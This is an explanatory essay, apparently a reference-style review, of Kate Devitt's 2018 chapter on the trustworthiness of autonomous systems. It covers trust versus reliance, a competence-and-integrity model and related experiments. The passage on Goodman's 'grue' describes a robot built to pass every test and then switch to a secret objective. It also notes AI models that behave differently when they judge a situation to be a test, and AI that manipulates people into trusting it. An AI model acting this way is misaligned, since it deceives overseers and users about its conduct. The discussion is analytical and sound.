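# Kate Devitt's "Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems" (2018)

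## The chapter, its three questions, and the difference between trust and reliance

*Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2018) is a book chapter by S. Kate Devitt about what makes robots and AI programs deserve trust. Devitt, a philosopher, worked at Queensland University of Technology in Brisbane when the chapter was published, with affiliations in engineering and law. She later became chief scientist of Trusted Autonomous Systems, an Australian defence research centre. In the chapter, she draws on philosophy, psychology and management research to propose a framework, and she reports no experiment of her own.

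Hussein Abbass, Jason Scholz and Darryn Reid (2018) edited the book, *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, which Springer published open access. Abbass was at the University of New South Wales, while Scholz and Reid worked for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The book has three parts, on autonomy, on trust, and on the two combined. In their introduction, the editors observe that researchers usually start with trust between people and ask which parts of it carry over to machines. They find this too narrow, because in a partnership between two autonomous parties the machine must also decide whether to trust the human. They therefore open the part on trust with a chapter about human-robot interaction and put Devitt's after it. Devitt still mostly follows the usual approach, and much of the difficulty in her chapter lies in deciding how much of human trust applies to machines.

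Devitt's practical starting point is the failure of robotics after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. Despite decades of robotics research, Japan had no robot that could go in to turn off valves or look for leaks. DARPA, the US military's research agency, responded with a competition in which robots had to open a door, turn a valve, drive a car and walk over rubble. Nearly all the first entrants fell over or could not finish, even with human teams controlling them. Yet people already depended on adaptive phones, oil-drilling software and self-driving modes in cars, and Devitt argued that it was time to work out what it means to trust such systems.

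### Definitions and questions

Devitt defines an autonomous system as a robot, AI program or other software that operates without human control. She contrasts it with an automated system, which pursues predefined goals in a largely predictable way, like the old Japanese mechanical dolls called karakuri. An autonomous system learns and adapts to its surroundings, so its behaviour becomes less predictable over time.

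Trust is a psychological state in which a person accepts being vulnerable because they are confident that others will not exploit them. Trustworthiness is the property of an agent or organisation that leads others to trust it.

Taken literally, this definition counts swindlers as trustworthy, since they engender trust too. Durán and Pozzi's survey of the philosophical debate, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025), gives the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without a medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, but she did not deserve it. Devitt also seems to want the stricter sense, in which being trustworthy means deserving trust. She later imagines a robot that passes every test, wins people's trust and then betrays them, and she calls it untrustworthy.

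Economists, psychologists and sociologists each define trust in their own way, and Devitt gathers their work under three questions:

1. Who or what is trustworthy? This is a question of metaphysics, about what kind of property trustworthiness is and what it consists of.
2. How do we know who or what is trustworthy? Here she covers both gut reactions, for instance to a robot's eyes or voice, and reasons that a person could state.
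3. What or whom should we trust? This one concerns norms.

On norms, Devitt holds that designers should build machines on the best available theories of logic, rationality and ethics, and that people should trust the humans and machines that take care of their interests and obey the law. She admits that these norms settle little. A careful driver will cross double yellow lines to get around a fallen branch, and nobody objects. A self-driving car would need computational versions of "obstruction" and "safe" before anyone could trust it to do the same. Experts also disagree about which ethical principles are right, and some doubt that there are any to program.

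Devitt asks whether measures of trust between people can serve as targets for machines, and leaves the question open. Surveys ask respondents how far they trust a generic person, from 0 to 10, and economists have found that productivity peaks where the average answer is about 7. People who trust less miss opportunities, while those who trust more get cheated more often. Whether designers should aim for a 7 depends partly on whether people's attitude to a machine counts as trust.

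### A disposition and a relation

Devitt suggests that trustworthiness is both dispositional and relational. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Fragility is a disposition, for example, because a fragile vase is one that breaks easily. Tallness is relational because it depends on a comparison, whereas height is intrinsic because a person would have it even if nobody else existed.

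Devitt gives the example of an employee who builds a reputation with a manager over a three-month probation. By the end, the manager judges that the employee can be trusted to do certain tasks, alongside certain colleagues, in that workplace. Devitt says that anyone who wants to extend this judgment to other work needs an argument that trustworthiness transfers.

Several judges, human or machine, can also pool their judgments. In some wireless sensor networks, beacon devices report locations. Neighbouring devices check whether those reports are accurate, and an algorithm combines the checks into a reputation for each beacon.

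The comparison with fragility fits awkwardly with Devitt's statement that trustworthiness is "established" by one agent's subjective judgment of another. A vase is fragile whether or not anyone has noticed, but if the manager's judgment established the employee's trustworthiness, the manager could never be wrong about it. More plausibly, probation gives the manager evidence of a disposition, and the relation determines which people and tasks the disposition holds for.

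Devitt's account of the disposition begins with reliability and accuracy. A sailor can trust a ship's compass if it keeps pointing to magnetic north as the deck rises and falls. If she lands on the wrong shore, she may wonder whether nearby iron nails deflected the needle. Devitt then widens reliability in two directions. A rescue dog may have to dig through an avalanche for the first time, and its handlers rely on it to cope. Devitt calls this adaptability a higher-order reliability, in which the dog's capacity to adjust stays constant while its actions vary.

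The other addition is redundancy, which means duplicating parts so that the whole can stay dependable when some of them fail. According to Devitt, the Space Shuttle carried five identical general-purpose computers, four working as a redundant set and the fifth handling non-critical calculations. This protects well against one machine breaking down, but less well against a mistake common to all of them. Abbass and colleagues mention this danger when they introduce another chapter, on swarms of identical robots, where any design fault in one robot is present in every other. Devitt lists software bugs and reasoning errors, which identical copies can share, among the likely failures of autonomous systems, along with broken hardware.

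### Whether people can trust a machine

Devitt quotes a slogan from research on automation, "No trust, no use", and then describes people who use services they do not trust. They accept the privacy policies of apps and websites, knowing that the company may share their data and change the terms at any time, because the service is too useful to refuse. They rely on the service, meaning they act on the expectation that it will work, but they do not trust it.

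Many philosophers think that people's dealings with machines can never be more than this. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Trust requires certain attitudes or commitments in the one trusted.
2. Machines have no such attitudes or commitments.
3. So people can rely on machines but cannot trust them.

The usual support for the claim about attitudes is a test that the philosopher Annette Baier proposed in 1986. People feel betrayed when their trust fails, but only disappointed when their reliance does. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an alarm clock that breaks disappoints its owner but does not betray her. Philosophers disagree about what must be added to reliance to make betrayal possible. Baier's answer was goodwill towards the person who trusts.

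Katherine Hawley's 2014 paper *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* argues that commitment distinguishes trust from reliance. On her definition, quoted in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, one person trusts another to do a task when she believes the other has a commitment to do it and relies on the other to meet it. She distrusts the other if she believes the commitment exists but doesn't rely on the other to meet it. People rely on a shelf to hold their books, but they don't think it has made a commitment, and they don't blame it when it falls. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells Hawley's example of someone who regularly eats a colleague's leftover lunch. This is reliance, because the colleague never agreed to provide food. If the two start planning their lunches together, a missed lunch may deserve an apology.

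On Hawley's account, a user who cannot trust a machine need not distrust it, because distrust also presupposes a commitment. But her definition of distrust is too broad. A shopper may know that an online retailer keeps its promise of delivery by Christmas and still choose to support a local shop instead. She recognises the retailer's commitment and does not rely on it, so by Hawley's definition she distrusts the retailer, which is clearly wrong. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* corrects this by counting a refusal to rely as distrust only when doubts about the other party explain it. The corrected definition still requires a commitment, so the conclusion about machines does not change.

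Devitt grants that autonomous systems have no intrinsic care for humans and no desire of their own to protect a reputation, but she suggests that the tradition of building psychological attitudes into trust may be "misplaced", or may need rethinking for the design of such systems. She prefers to start from management research, which studies organisations as well as people and divides trust into competence and integrity. A user's trust could then rest on the reliable operation of a machine built by a high-integrity organisation. Another way to defend trust in machines, which Devitt does not take, is to deny that they lack commitments. Hawley counts commitments that a role confers, and Durán and Pozzi list several philosophers who credit AI systems with minimal agency and commitments of their own.

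Devitt starts from a different assumption but gives no argument that trust is possible without attitudes. Her own definition of trust also counts against her, because confidence that others will not exploit you makes most sense when they are capable of exploiting you.

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, made the philosophers' case against a European Commission expert group's proposal that AI itself could be trustworthy. Ryan compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trust is a prediction about what someone will do, whatever their motive. The affective account adds goodwill, and the normative account adds a commitment to the relationship that the trusted party can be held responsible for.

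| What trust involves | Accounts that require it | Can AI meet it, according to Ryan? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the other will do the task | All three | Yes |
| Belief that the other is competent | All three | Yes |
| Vulnerability to what the other does | All three | Yes |
| The possibility of betrayal | Affective and normative | No |
| The right motive | Affective (goodwill) and normative (commitment) | No |

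AI therefore satisfies the rational account, but Ryan argues that this account describes reliance rather than trust. In Ryan's example, a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his conduct and rely on it, but few would say that they trust him. AI fails the affective account because nothing matters to it, and the normative account because it cannot bear responsibility. Ryan limited the argument to narrow AI, which is built for specific tasks, and general-purpose models have since become common. However, the ability to do more tasks would not by itself give AI feelings or make it able to bear responsibility.

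Ryan also worries that calling a machine trustworthy lets its makers avoid responsibility. If a fault in a self-driving car's software causes a crash, the manufacturer should answer for it, however independently the car was driving. Devitt and Ryan are closer here than their vocabulary suggests, since Ryan allows trust in the companies behind AI, and Devitt considers that integrity may matter in the engineers and companies rather than in the systems.

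In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen rejects the premise that we can trust only things that have attitudes. Nguyen accepts that one kind of trust applies only to agents, but describes a second kind, which is relying on something while being disposed not to question whether it will do its job. An experienced climber trusts the rope in this sense, giving it no thought and concentrating on the climb, while a beginner relies on it just as heavily but keeps worrying. People who have been through earthquakes say that the ground betrayed them. Nguyen argues that they had made the ground part of their own activity, so its failure felt like the failure of their own hands or memory.

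Ryan could answer that such talk is metaphorical, and Nguyen concedes that intuitions about words will not settle the matter. Nguyen's own car accident is better evidence. Afterwards, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their goodwill, but could no longer drive without suspicion. Nguyen had lost something that was neither reliance nor a belief about motives. Other drivers are agents, but a person's attitude to the ground can change in the same way.

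With this account, Devitt could say that people trust machines and not have to claim that machines have motives. She describes the unquestioning attitude herself when she notes that people follow Google Maps without knowing how it works or minding that they don't know. But Nguyen's definition covers only what trust in a machine could be and leaves open when a machine deserves it. A climber can have the same unquestioning attitude towards a frayed rope. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, also argues that people really do trust objects, but holds that they shouldn't.

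Nguyen also gives a reason to doubt that trust in the maker can substitute for trust in the machine. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope wants to know its history, which she can't learn from the manufacturer's good intentions. By Devitt's definition, autonomous systems keep changing as they learn, so a company's integrity when it built one is limited evidence of how that system will behave after a year in use.

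## Competence and integrity as the two parts of trust

Devitt's model makes trust depend on competence and integrity. Competence consists of skills, reliability and experience, and integrity consists of motives, honesty and character. In symbols,

T = f(C, I)

where T stands for trust, C for competence and I for integrity. On this view, people trust someone who can do the job and who also tries hard, is open about what they are doing and takes responsibility for it.

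Connelly, Crook and colleagues (2018, published online in 2015) list the same six parts in *Competence- and Integrity-Based Trust in Interorganizational Relationships*. They study trust between firms, and imagine one that needs a manufacturing partner. Company A has made similar products cheaply and on time for years, but its leaders face accusations of treating staff badly and misleading customers. Company B's leaders have a reputation for honesty, but the company has never made anything like the product. To find out which kind of trust matters more, Connelly and colleagues combined 150 samples covering 37,366 relationships between organisations and looked at the costs that arise after two firms sign a contract, such as monitoring and haggling. These costs were 0.51 standard deviations lower when integrity-based trust was one standard deviation higher, compared with 0.05 for competence-based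 trust.

The tenfold difference is in costs, however, and does not show how much each part adds to trust overall. Some of the sorting is also debatable. Connelly and colleagues counted doubts about whether a supplier would keep its promises as doubts about competence, but many people would call them doubts about integrity.

Devitt takes three claims about the difference between the two parts from this literature:

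- A single failure of integrity can end trust in a way that a single failure of competence does not.
- People carry judgments of integrity over from one kind of task to another, but judge competence task by task.
- Trust in someone's integrity reduces the fear that they will exploit an opportunity, and trust in their competence does not.

Connelly and colleagues make the same three claims. They credit the last to a 2004 paper by Lui and Ngo. Devitt credits it to a 2002 paper by Luo on joint ventures, and may have confused the two papers. One of her examples fits the second claim badly. She writes that patients don't care whether a surgeon is nice to his in-laws at Christmas, as long as he can remove the tumour.

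A better-known model, which Roger Mayer and two colleagues published in 1995, has three parts: ability, benevolence and integrity. Singh and Mayer apply it to AI in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*. Ability is roughly Devitt's competence. Benevolence means looking after the trusting person's interests, and integrity means following values that person finds acceptable. If a bank's AI favours married couples when it decides on mortgages, a married couple who think this unfair could see the system as benevolent towards them but lacking in integrity. Devitt's model has no separate place for benevolence, which would have to come under motives. Connelly and colleagues merged benevolence with integrity because personal attachment matters less between firms. The distinction seems worth keeping for AI systems, because they often serve some people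 at the expense of others.

### The unspecified function

Devitt never specifies f, and the model's predictions depend on which function is used. Suppose a system scores 0.9 out of 1 for competence and 0.1 for integrity (the example is not Devitt's). Trust is 0.5 if f averages the two scores and 0.09 if it multiplies them. If integrity then drops to zero because someone proves that the system's makers lied, the average is still 0.45 but the product is zero, so of these two functions only the product allows one integrity failure to destroy trust.

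But the product treats competence in the same way, so it doesn't explain why integrity should be more fragile. To explain that, the model must also assume that one lie lowers people's estimate of integrity much more than one mistake lowers their estimate of competence. This assumption is about how people learn from evidence, and it could be true whatever f is. Connelly and colleagues couldn't examine how the two kinds of trust interact, so their data can't help to choose between the functions.

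### What one failure costs

The assumption about learning has a basis in earlier psychological research, which Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) explain in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*. Competent people sometimes perform badly, but incompetent people can't perform well, so a success is better evidence about competence than a failure is. A failure is better evidence about honesty, because dishonest people often behave honestly when it suits them, but people assume that honest people never cheat. People therefore consider someone a home-run hitter after one home run and an embezzler after one theft from the company.

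Devitt cites Kim and colleagues for the claim that one integrity failure damages trust more than one competence failure, but their experiments were about how to repair trust. Participants played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and watched a video of a job interview in which the recruiter mentioned a rumour that the applicant had once filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. Some participants heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised or denied it.

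In a pilot study, 71 students rated the applicant on a scale from 1 to 7 just before the accusation and again just after it, before she could respond. Only these ratings show how much the accusation itself reduced trust.

| Rating | Accused of not knowing the rules | Accused of doing it on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Her competence | 5.64 to 2.68 | 5.57 to 3.68 |
| Her integrity | 5.32 to 3.51 | 5.11 to 2.14 |
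| Willingness to take a risk on her | 3.91 to 2.43 | 3.63 to 2.15 |
| Willingness to hire her | 5.28 to 3.26 | 4.84 to 2.00 |
| Responsibility they would give her | 3.92 to 2.40 | 3.77 to 1.96 |

Willingness to hire her fell by 2.84 points after the accusation of dishonesty and by 2.02 after the accusation of incompetence. Willingness to take a risk on her fell by 1.48 points in both groups. Kim and colleagues did not test whether any of these differences could be due to chance, so the pilot offers only weak support for Devitt's claim. Each accusation also damaged beliefs about both her competence and her integrity, which suggests that the two are less separate in people's minds than in the model.

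In the first main study, 200 participants rated the applicant's integrity. When the accusation was about competence, they rated it at 5.32 if she apologised and 4.27 if she denied it. When the accusation was about honesty, the ratings were 2.73 for an apology and 4.39 for a denial. In the second study, 444 participants also read an official ruling that she was guilty or innocent, and the overall pattern held. Participants who learned that she had cheated and then lied about it rated her integrity at 2.72, about the same as when she had confessed (2.63), but they were much less willing to hire her. Fuoli et al. report that experiments in 2007 and 2013 also found that denial works better than apology after an accusation of dishonesty.

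Averaged over the applicant's responses, the type of accusation made little difference to how far participants were willing to trust her. In the first study, they gave slightly less responsibility to the applicant accused of incompetence, which is the opposite of what Devitt's claim predicts. Kurt Dirks, one of the researchers, claimed more narrowly in a Washington University press release, *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, that trust is very hard to repair once people blame a breach on someone's integrity. The experiments support this claim better than Devitt's, at least for someone who admits the breach.

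### Errors by machines

Devitt thinks one inaccuracy can destroy trust in an AI system's competence, even after many successes, although people forgive each other's mistakes. Her two examples are a Google AI that identified wavy vertical lines as a starfish and a fatal crash in which a Tesla on autopilot could not tell the light reflected by a truck from the light of the sky. Human drivers make such errors all the time, but this crash received far more media scrutiny and left people unsure whether to trust the technology.

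The starfish example does not support the claim. Devitt's source, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), describes a deliberate attempt to deceive an image classifier. The classifier was a publicly available version of AlexNet, not a Google system. Over thousands of rounds, a program made random changes to images and kept those that AlexNet labelled with the most confidence. People could not recognise the resulting patterns, but AlexNet labelled them as familiar objects with at least 99.6% confidence. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water.

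The study did not measure anyone's trust. AlexNet's first guess was also wrong for 42.6% of ordinary test photographs, so anyone who relied on it would already have seen many mistakes. The images show that machines can make errors that people don't make, and this may be why one machine error can weigh so heavily. By Kim and colleagues' reasoning, people excuse a bad performance because competent people sometimes perform badly too. That excuse doesn't apply here, because no competent person would feel certain that a pattern of wavy lines is a starfish.

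Experiments with robots suggest that one error seriously damages trust without ending it. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot completed a task, then failed according to a script, then tried to repair trust with facial expressions and sounds. When it failed, participants' rating of how well it met the needs of the task fell from 86 to 41 out of 100. Ratings of its competence and consistency had reached the 70s before the failure and recovered to the low 60s after the repair attempt.

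People may follow a robot's bad advice. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), participants solved reasoning puzzles with help from a robot that gave wrong answers to five of the puzzles. The researchers varied the robot's competence and attentiveness, and counted how often participants copied its wrong answers. They sum up the result in their subtitle, "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong". If attentiveness can make up for mistakes, trust behaves more like an average of its parts than a product of them. But attentiveness is closer to Mayer's benevolence than to honesty, so this may not hold for integrity as a whole.

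How a system responds to its errors also affects trust. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of chatbots, reviews earlier experiments. In one, people found AI agents that corrected their own errors more capable than agents that made none. In another, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust in a robot after repeated failures. Showing that the system had improved raised trust above its original level.

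When an AI system supports a human expert, people may blame the expert for mistakes. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) had participants judge experts who succeeded or failed. Among the 219 who judged an expert with AI support, failure lowered trust in the expert but had no significant effect on trust in the AI. But the error was the expert's, so this is little evidence of how people react when the AI is at fault. None of these experiments showed participants the same mistake made by a machine and by a person, which would be necessary to test Devitt's comparison between the two.

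### Whether reliability is a part or a sign

A reviewer of Devitt's chapter objected that the model confuses what produces competence (skills and experience) with what only indicates it (reliability). Devitt agreed that reliability does not produce competence, but insisted that it is a property of a trustworthy system and more than a sign. She gave the example of a skilled carpenter with years of experience whose divorce leads him to drink. He becomes unreliable, and for that period he is incompetent, although his skills and experience are unchanged.

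The example shows that skills and experience are not enough for competence. But the reviewer could still reply that drinking made the carpenter less competent and that his unreliable work was evidence of this. A better defence would be that doing a job dependably is part of what "competent" means. But then reliability should not be listed beside skills and experience, which help produce competence. Anyone who scored a system on all three would count some things twice, because a more skilled system usually fails less often.

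The carpenter example also shows how close competence and integrity are in the model. A customer whose kitchen the carpenter left half finished might complain about his character as much as his work. Devitt accepted that the model needed much more work, and an Australian defence report revised it in 2020.

### Whose integrity, and what honesty requires

Integrity is harder to apply to machines than competence. Devitt wrote in 2018 that engineers had built little that deserved to be called motives or character. Clever programming sometimes made people think otherwise, as with ELIZA, an early chatbot that won trust with simple grammatical tricks. She is therefore inclined to look for integrity in a system's makers. As long as they can honestly explain its technical details to regulators and other experts, the system need not convey anything about integrity to its users.

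Singh and Mayer prefer to judge the technology and the organisation together. They warn that talk of a machine's beliefs and intentions can hide people's part in what it does. They also point out that several organisations may share responsibility for one machine. For example, Chrysler may build a rental car that Hertz owns, a customer drives and a contractor maintains. The same would be true of a self-driving car, so a passenger would depend on more than the manufacturer's honesty.

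Devitt worries about honesty because most operators could not understand a complex system's computations even if someone explained them in plain language. But this is a problem of transparency rather than honesty. A witness can be honest without knowing how her memory works, as long as she reports what she remembers and how sure she is. By the same standard, an opaque system should accurately report what it did, why, and how confident it is. Outsiders can check some of these reports without following the computations, for instance by comparing the system's stated confidence with how often it is right.

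AlexNet's certainty about the starfish fails this test, although nobody would call it a lie. If a system has no intention to deceive, a false report about itself is just another error, and honesty is a kind of reliability. The makers' intentions can change this. Singh and Mayer ask whether a bank's AI gives truthful justifications for its loan decisions. If the bank designed it to give applicants respectable reasons that played no part in the decision, the applicants could fairly complain of dishonesty even if the system itself intended nothing.

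Devitt wonders whether people expect honesty from machines as they do from each other. To some extent they seem to. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* cites research in which agents that took responsibility for their errors gained trust because they seemed honest. But a designer can program an apology as easily as ELIZA's tricks, so a machine's seeming honest is poor evidence of its integrity.

### Norms and empathy

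Character leads to the chapter's third question, whom or what people should trust, because someone of good character acts on good principles. Logic is the easiest of the norms that Devitt wants autonomous systems to follow, since computers already run on it and robots increasingly use probability theory to decide under uncertainty.

Obeying the law, in which Devitt includes human rights law and the Geneva Conventions, is harder. When a fallen branch blocks the road, a self-driving car must either break the law by crossing the double line or strand its passenger. If it crosses, it needs some principle for deciding when breaking the law is acceptable.

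Devitt looks to ethical theories for such principles:

- Consequentialists judge actions by their results. They would accept self-driving cars that greatly reduced road deaths, even if the cars occasionally killed a bystander.
- Deontologists judge actions by duties. They might require a system to keep a secure record of its software and decisions for courts and insurers, even if the records ended up hurting poorer people most.
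- Virtue ethicists look for good character, which develops through experience. On Devitt's version, people can trust a system that made the best decision possible in its context, given its operating parameters.

These theories sometimes agree. For example, both consequentialists and deontologists can support a rescue robot that follows triage rules. But the standard Devitt draws from virtue ethics is too lenient. The Tesla may have made the best decision available to a car that could not tell a truck from the sky, but its driver still should not have trusted it to see the truck.

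As an alternative to programming systems with a disputed ethical theory, Devitt considers training them to get along in groups by learning what others expect. The management definition of integrity offers another alternative. Kim and colleagues, following Mayer, count people as having integrity if they stick to principles that the person trusting them finds acceptable. A passenger can judge a car by this standard without knowing which ethical theory is true. However, passengers might then consider a car that puts them first to have integrity, while pedestrians might disagree.

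Finally, Devitt asks whether people would trust a machine that followed every norm but had no empathy. Her example of the surgeon suggests that they would for a single operation. She contrasts this with trust in a life partner, which lasts for years and covers many kinds of risk, so empathy plausibly matters more. The experiment with the attentive robot suggests that designers can gain some of the same trust by giving a machine the outward signs of attention. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *Rossum's Universal Robots*, the makers give their robots real emotions to make them more productive. Devitt argues that if a machine with emotions could suffer, building trustworthy systems would also mean working out what rights they have.

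## Evidence, superhuman skill and the stakes of a decision

People often decide whether to trust a machine without examining it. Devitt calls trust implicit when it comes from gut reactions, such as liking a robot's big eyes, and explicit when it rests on reasons, such as the robot's record of good work.

Robot designers already know how to win implicit trust. PARO, a therapy robot for elderly people, looks like a baby harp seal. Kismet has humanlike eyes, eyebrows and lips, and it mimics emotions. Tom Gruber, who worked on Apple's assistant Siri, said that people used it more when it had a better voice. Movement alone can be enough. Viewers of online videos felt sorry for a Boston Dynamics robot that struggled to stay upright after someone kicked it. But a robot that looks almost human can repel people, an effect called the uncanny valley.

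Later studies support part of this. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, a 2026 study of AI translation, cites an experiment in which people trusted a self-driving vehicle more when it had humanlike features. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 270 Reddit users about an AI assistant. Those who found it more humanlike also thought it more benevolent. But after accounting for how intelligent it seemed, the researchers found no reliable link between humanlikeness and ratings of its ability or integrity. These are correlations, but they suggest that humanlikeness may affect only part of trust.

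Devitt's example of Tesla drivers shows that the line between implicit and explicit trust can be unclear. The car looks nothing like a person, and its drivers know nothing about its algorithms, so she suggests that they trust it implicitly, perhaps because they admire Elon Musk. But a driver could give that admiration as a reason for trusting the car, even if it is a poor one.

### Trust without reasons, and trust through institutions

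The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that trust cannot require reasons, because most people could not find any for "the thousandth part" of what others tell them. On Devitt's reading, David Hume thought a listener should believe a speaker only if she had personally observed that he usually told the truth. Reid's view would allow a tourist to trust a stranger's directions to the station, while Hume's would not, because she has never observed whether he usually tells the truth.

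Devitt also describes a position between them, the philosopher Paul Faulkner's view that people need reasons to trust a speaker in general but don't need a new reason for each statement. The villagers in the fable had good grounds to ignore the boy who cried wolf, although he was right the last time.

Hume's standard is especially hard to meet for complex machines. Devitt's example is a ScanEagle drone that maps coastlines with hyperspectral sensors, which record many wavelengths of light. One operator might be able to confirm the drone's location and check that its sensors work, but not judge whether the resulting map is right. Since no individual can assess the whole system, Devitt proposes that trustworthy groups vouch for it:

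- regulators, who set limits for safe operation, license operators and oversee maintenance;
- the companies and institutions that design and build it;
- the teams that operate it.

She adds favourable environmental conditions to this list, but these can only help a system work and cannot vouch for it.

A user can then reason as Hume wanted, from the past honesty of regulators and companies to the present case. But few users have observed a regulator's record themselves. They know it from news reports and other people, so they still need some of Reid's willingness to believe what they are told. The groups must also be independent of each other. If a regulator approves a drone after reading only the manufacturer's test results, its approval adds little evidence beyond what the manufacturer already provided.

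Devitt also recognises that a company's good record with older aircraft provides little evidence about a radically new one. For such systems, she recommends adding inference to the best explanation. Engineers might ask, for instance, whether sound design explains a successful trial better than easy conditions do. She proposes that each organisation combine its evidence into a weighted score with a threshold for trust, but she suggests no weights.

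### The robot that passes every test

Devitt's hardest case for explicit trust comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

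Devitt describes grue things as looking green until 2025 and blue afterwards. This is not quite accurate, since the definition of grue doesn't require any emerald to change colour. But her robot does change, because malevolent programmers build it to behave well for years and then switch to a secret objective in 2025. It passes hundreds of real-world tests and thousands of simulated ones, and people come to depend on it before it betrays them.

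More tests of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose an inspector initially thinks that a robot is 1,000 times more likely to be honest than to have a hidden switch. Both kinds of robot would pass every test before 2025, so 10,000 passes should not change those odds. The tests can only rule out robots that would fail before then, such as one that often breaks down.

Inspectors might discover a robot's hidden objective by reading its program, setting its clock forward or investigating the people who built it. None of these methods is certain to work, and Devitt notes that someone might also activate a hidden objective remotely. Evidence about the makers' integrity therefore matters even when a machine's record is perfect. Researchers have since found signs that some AI models behave differently when they classify a situation as a test.

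The robot counts as trustworthy under Devitt's definition, at least until 2025, just as a successful swindler does. But her idea of trustworthiness as a disposition explains why the robot was never trustworthy, since it was always going to betray people in 2025. The definition should therefore refer to what a system would do, whether or not anyone trusts it.

### The competence hypothesis

Devitt proposes that more evidence of skill is a reason for more trust only up to a point. If integrity stays the same, trust rises with competence, peaks at about the human level, and then falls as a person or machine becomes too capable for ordinary people to understand. She calls the relationship roughly quadratic, meaning that its graph is hill-shaped. She says the idea needs testing, but thinks developers should have to show how trust can survive superhuman competence.

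She gives no equation. The simplest one with the right shape, offered here only as an illustration, is

T = 1 − (c − 1)²

where T is trust and c is competence, with 1 as the human level. A system at the human level gets full trust, T = 1. A system half as competent (c = 0.5) gets 0.75, and so does one that is half as competent again as a human (c = 1.5). At c = 2, trust is zero.

This symmetry is implausible. People distrust a weak system because it fails, whereas on Devitt's account they distrust a very strong one because they can't tell whether it is failing. There is no reason for these two worries to grow at the same rate. People also completely trust their pocket calculators, which are far more than twice as good at arithmetic as they are.

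A lopsided curve would avoid this objection, but it would still be unclear where the peak should be. In her summary, Devitt says trust increases until competence "far exceeds human comprehension", which could be well above the human level. She also says people demand more competence from a self-driving car than from a human driver. If so, a car that drove only as well as a person would not yet have earned the trust people give a human driver, and the peak for cars would have to be above that level.

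The hypothesis also assumes that more skilled systems are always harder to understand, but some superhuman systems are easy to understand and some poor ones are opaque. Devitt cites Michael Smithson's *Trusted autonomy under uncertainty* (2018), a chapter in the same book, for the point that people trust a system less when they don't know how it works or how it might fail. This supports a link between trust and understanding, but it isn't evidence that trust peaks when a system is as skilled as a human.

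### Move 37 and the platoon commander

Devitt's main illustration is a 2016 match between AlphaGo, an AI program that plays the board game Go, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone that shocked Lee so much that he left the table. The move proved very strong. Go players normally work out an opponent's style from the opponent's training, favourite books and earlier moves, and use it to predict their next moves. Lee could not do this with AlphaGo, and Devitt concludes that he could not trust the move.

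But Lee had no reason to trust AlphaGo, his opponent. His reaction shows that he didn't understand the move. A better test of trust would be whether a student would play move 37 on AlphaGo's advice. A student who knew AlphaGo's record might well play it.

Devitt then imagines AlphaGo as a platoon commander. It orders soldiers to a place that makes no sense to them and seems to risk their lives, or civilians' lives, unnecessarily. She says they "ought not trust the AI", even if it has proved more competent than human commanders. This is a claim about what soldiers should do, whereas the competence hypothesis predicts how people will react. Soldiers might follow the order when they shouldn't, or refuse it when following it would save them.

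The claim about what soldiers ought to do needs its own argument. Devitt points to their duty to disobey obviously unlawful orders, but an order can be baffling without being obviously unlawful. Soldiers also follow human orders they don't understand, because commanders often know things the soldiers don't. If the AI's record showed that its strange orders saved lives, distrusting it would lead to more deaths. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of AI assistants, counts failing to use an AI that outperforms people as an error, which it calls under-reliance.

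Devitt's conclusion is more convincing if the soldiers doubt the AI's integrity. A record of winning battles does not show how the AI weighs their lives against the objective, and they cannot work this out from an order they don't understand. This is a reason for caution about AI commanders, however skilled they are.

Some of Devitt's own examples count against the prediction. Tesla drivers took their hands off the wheel because they believed the car didn't need them. Operators of automated oil drills sometimes stopped supervising the system and sometimes ignored it and made their own decisions. She also fears that a very clever AI could learn to manipulate people into trusting it, in which case greater competence would produce more trust.

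### What experiments show

Devitt discusses one experiment in which a machine outperformed people, although she does not use it to test the hypothesis. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) had 24 people build Lego models in a mock factory, each working with a robot and a human assistant. Each team had to fetch and assemble eight kits of parts without getting in each other's way. The researchers varied who assigned the jobs, and every participant tried all three arrangements, in varying orders.

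| Who assigned the jobs | Average time to plan | Average time to assemble |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |
| The participant chose their own jobs and the robot assigned the rest | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
| The participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |

Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the jobs, although the researchers had expected them to prefer sharing control. One said that planning for three workers was "a headache" and that the robot did it much better. Another found "something soul-sucking" in taking the thinking away from workers.

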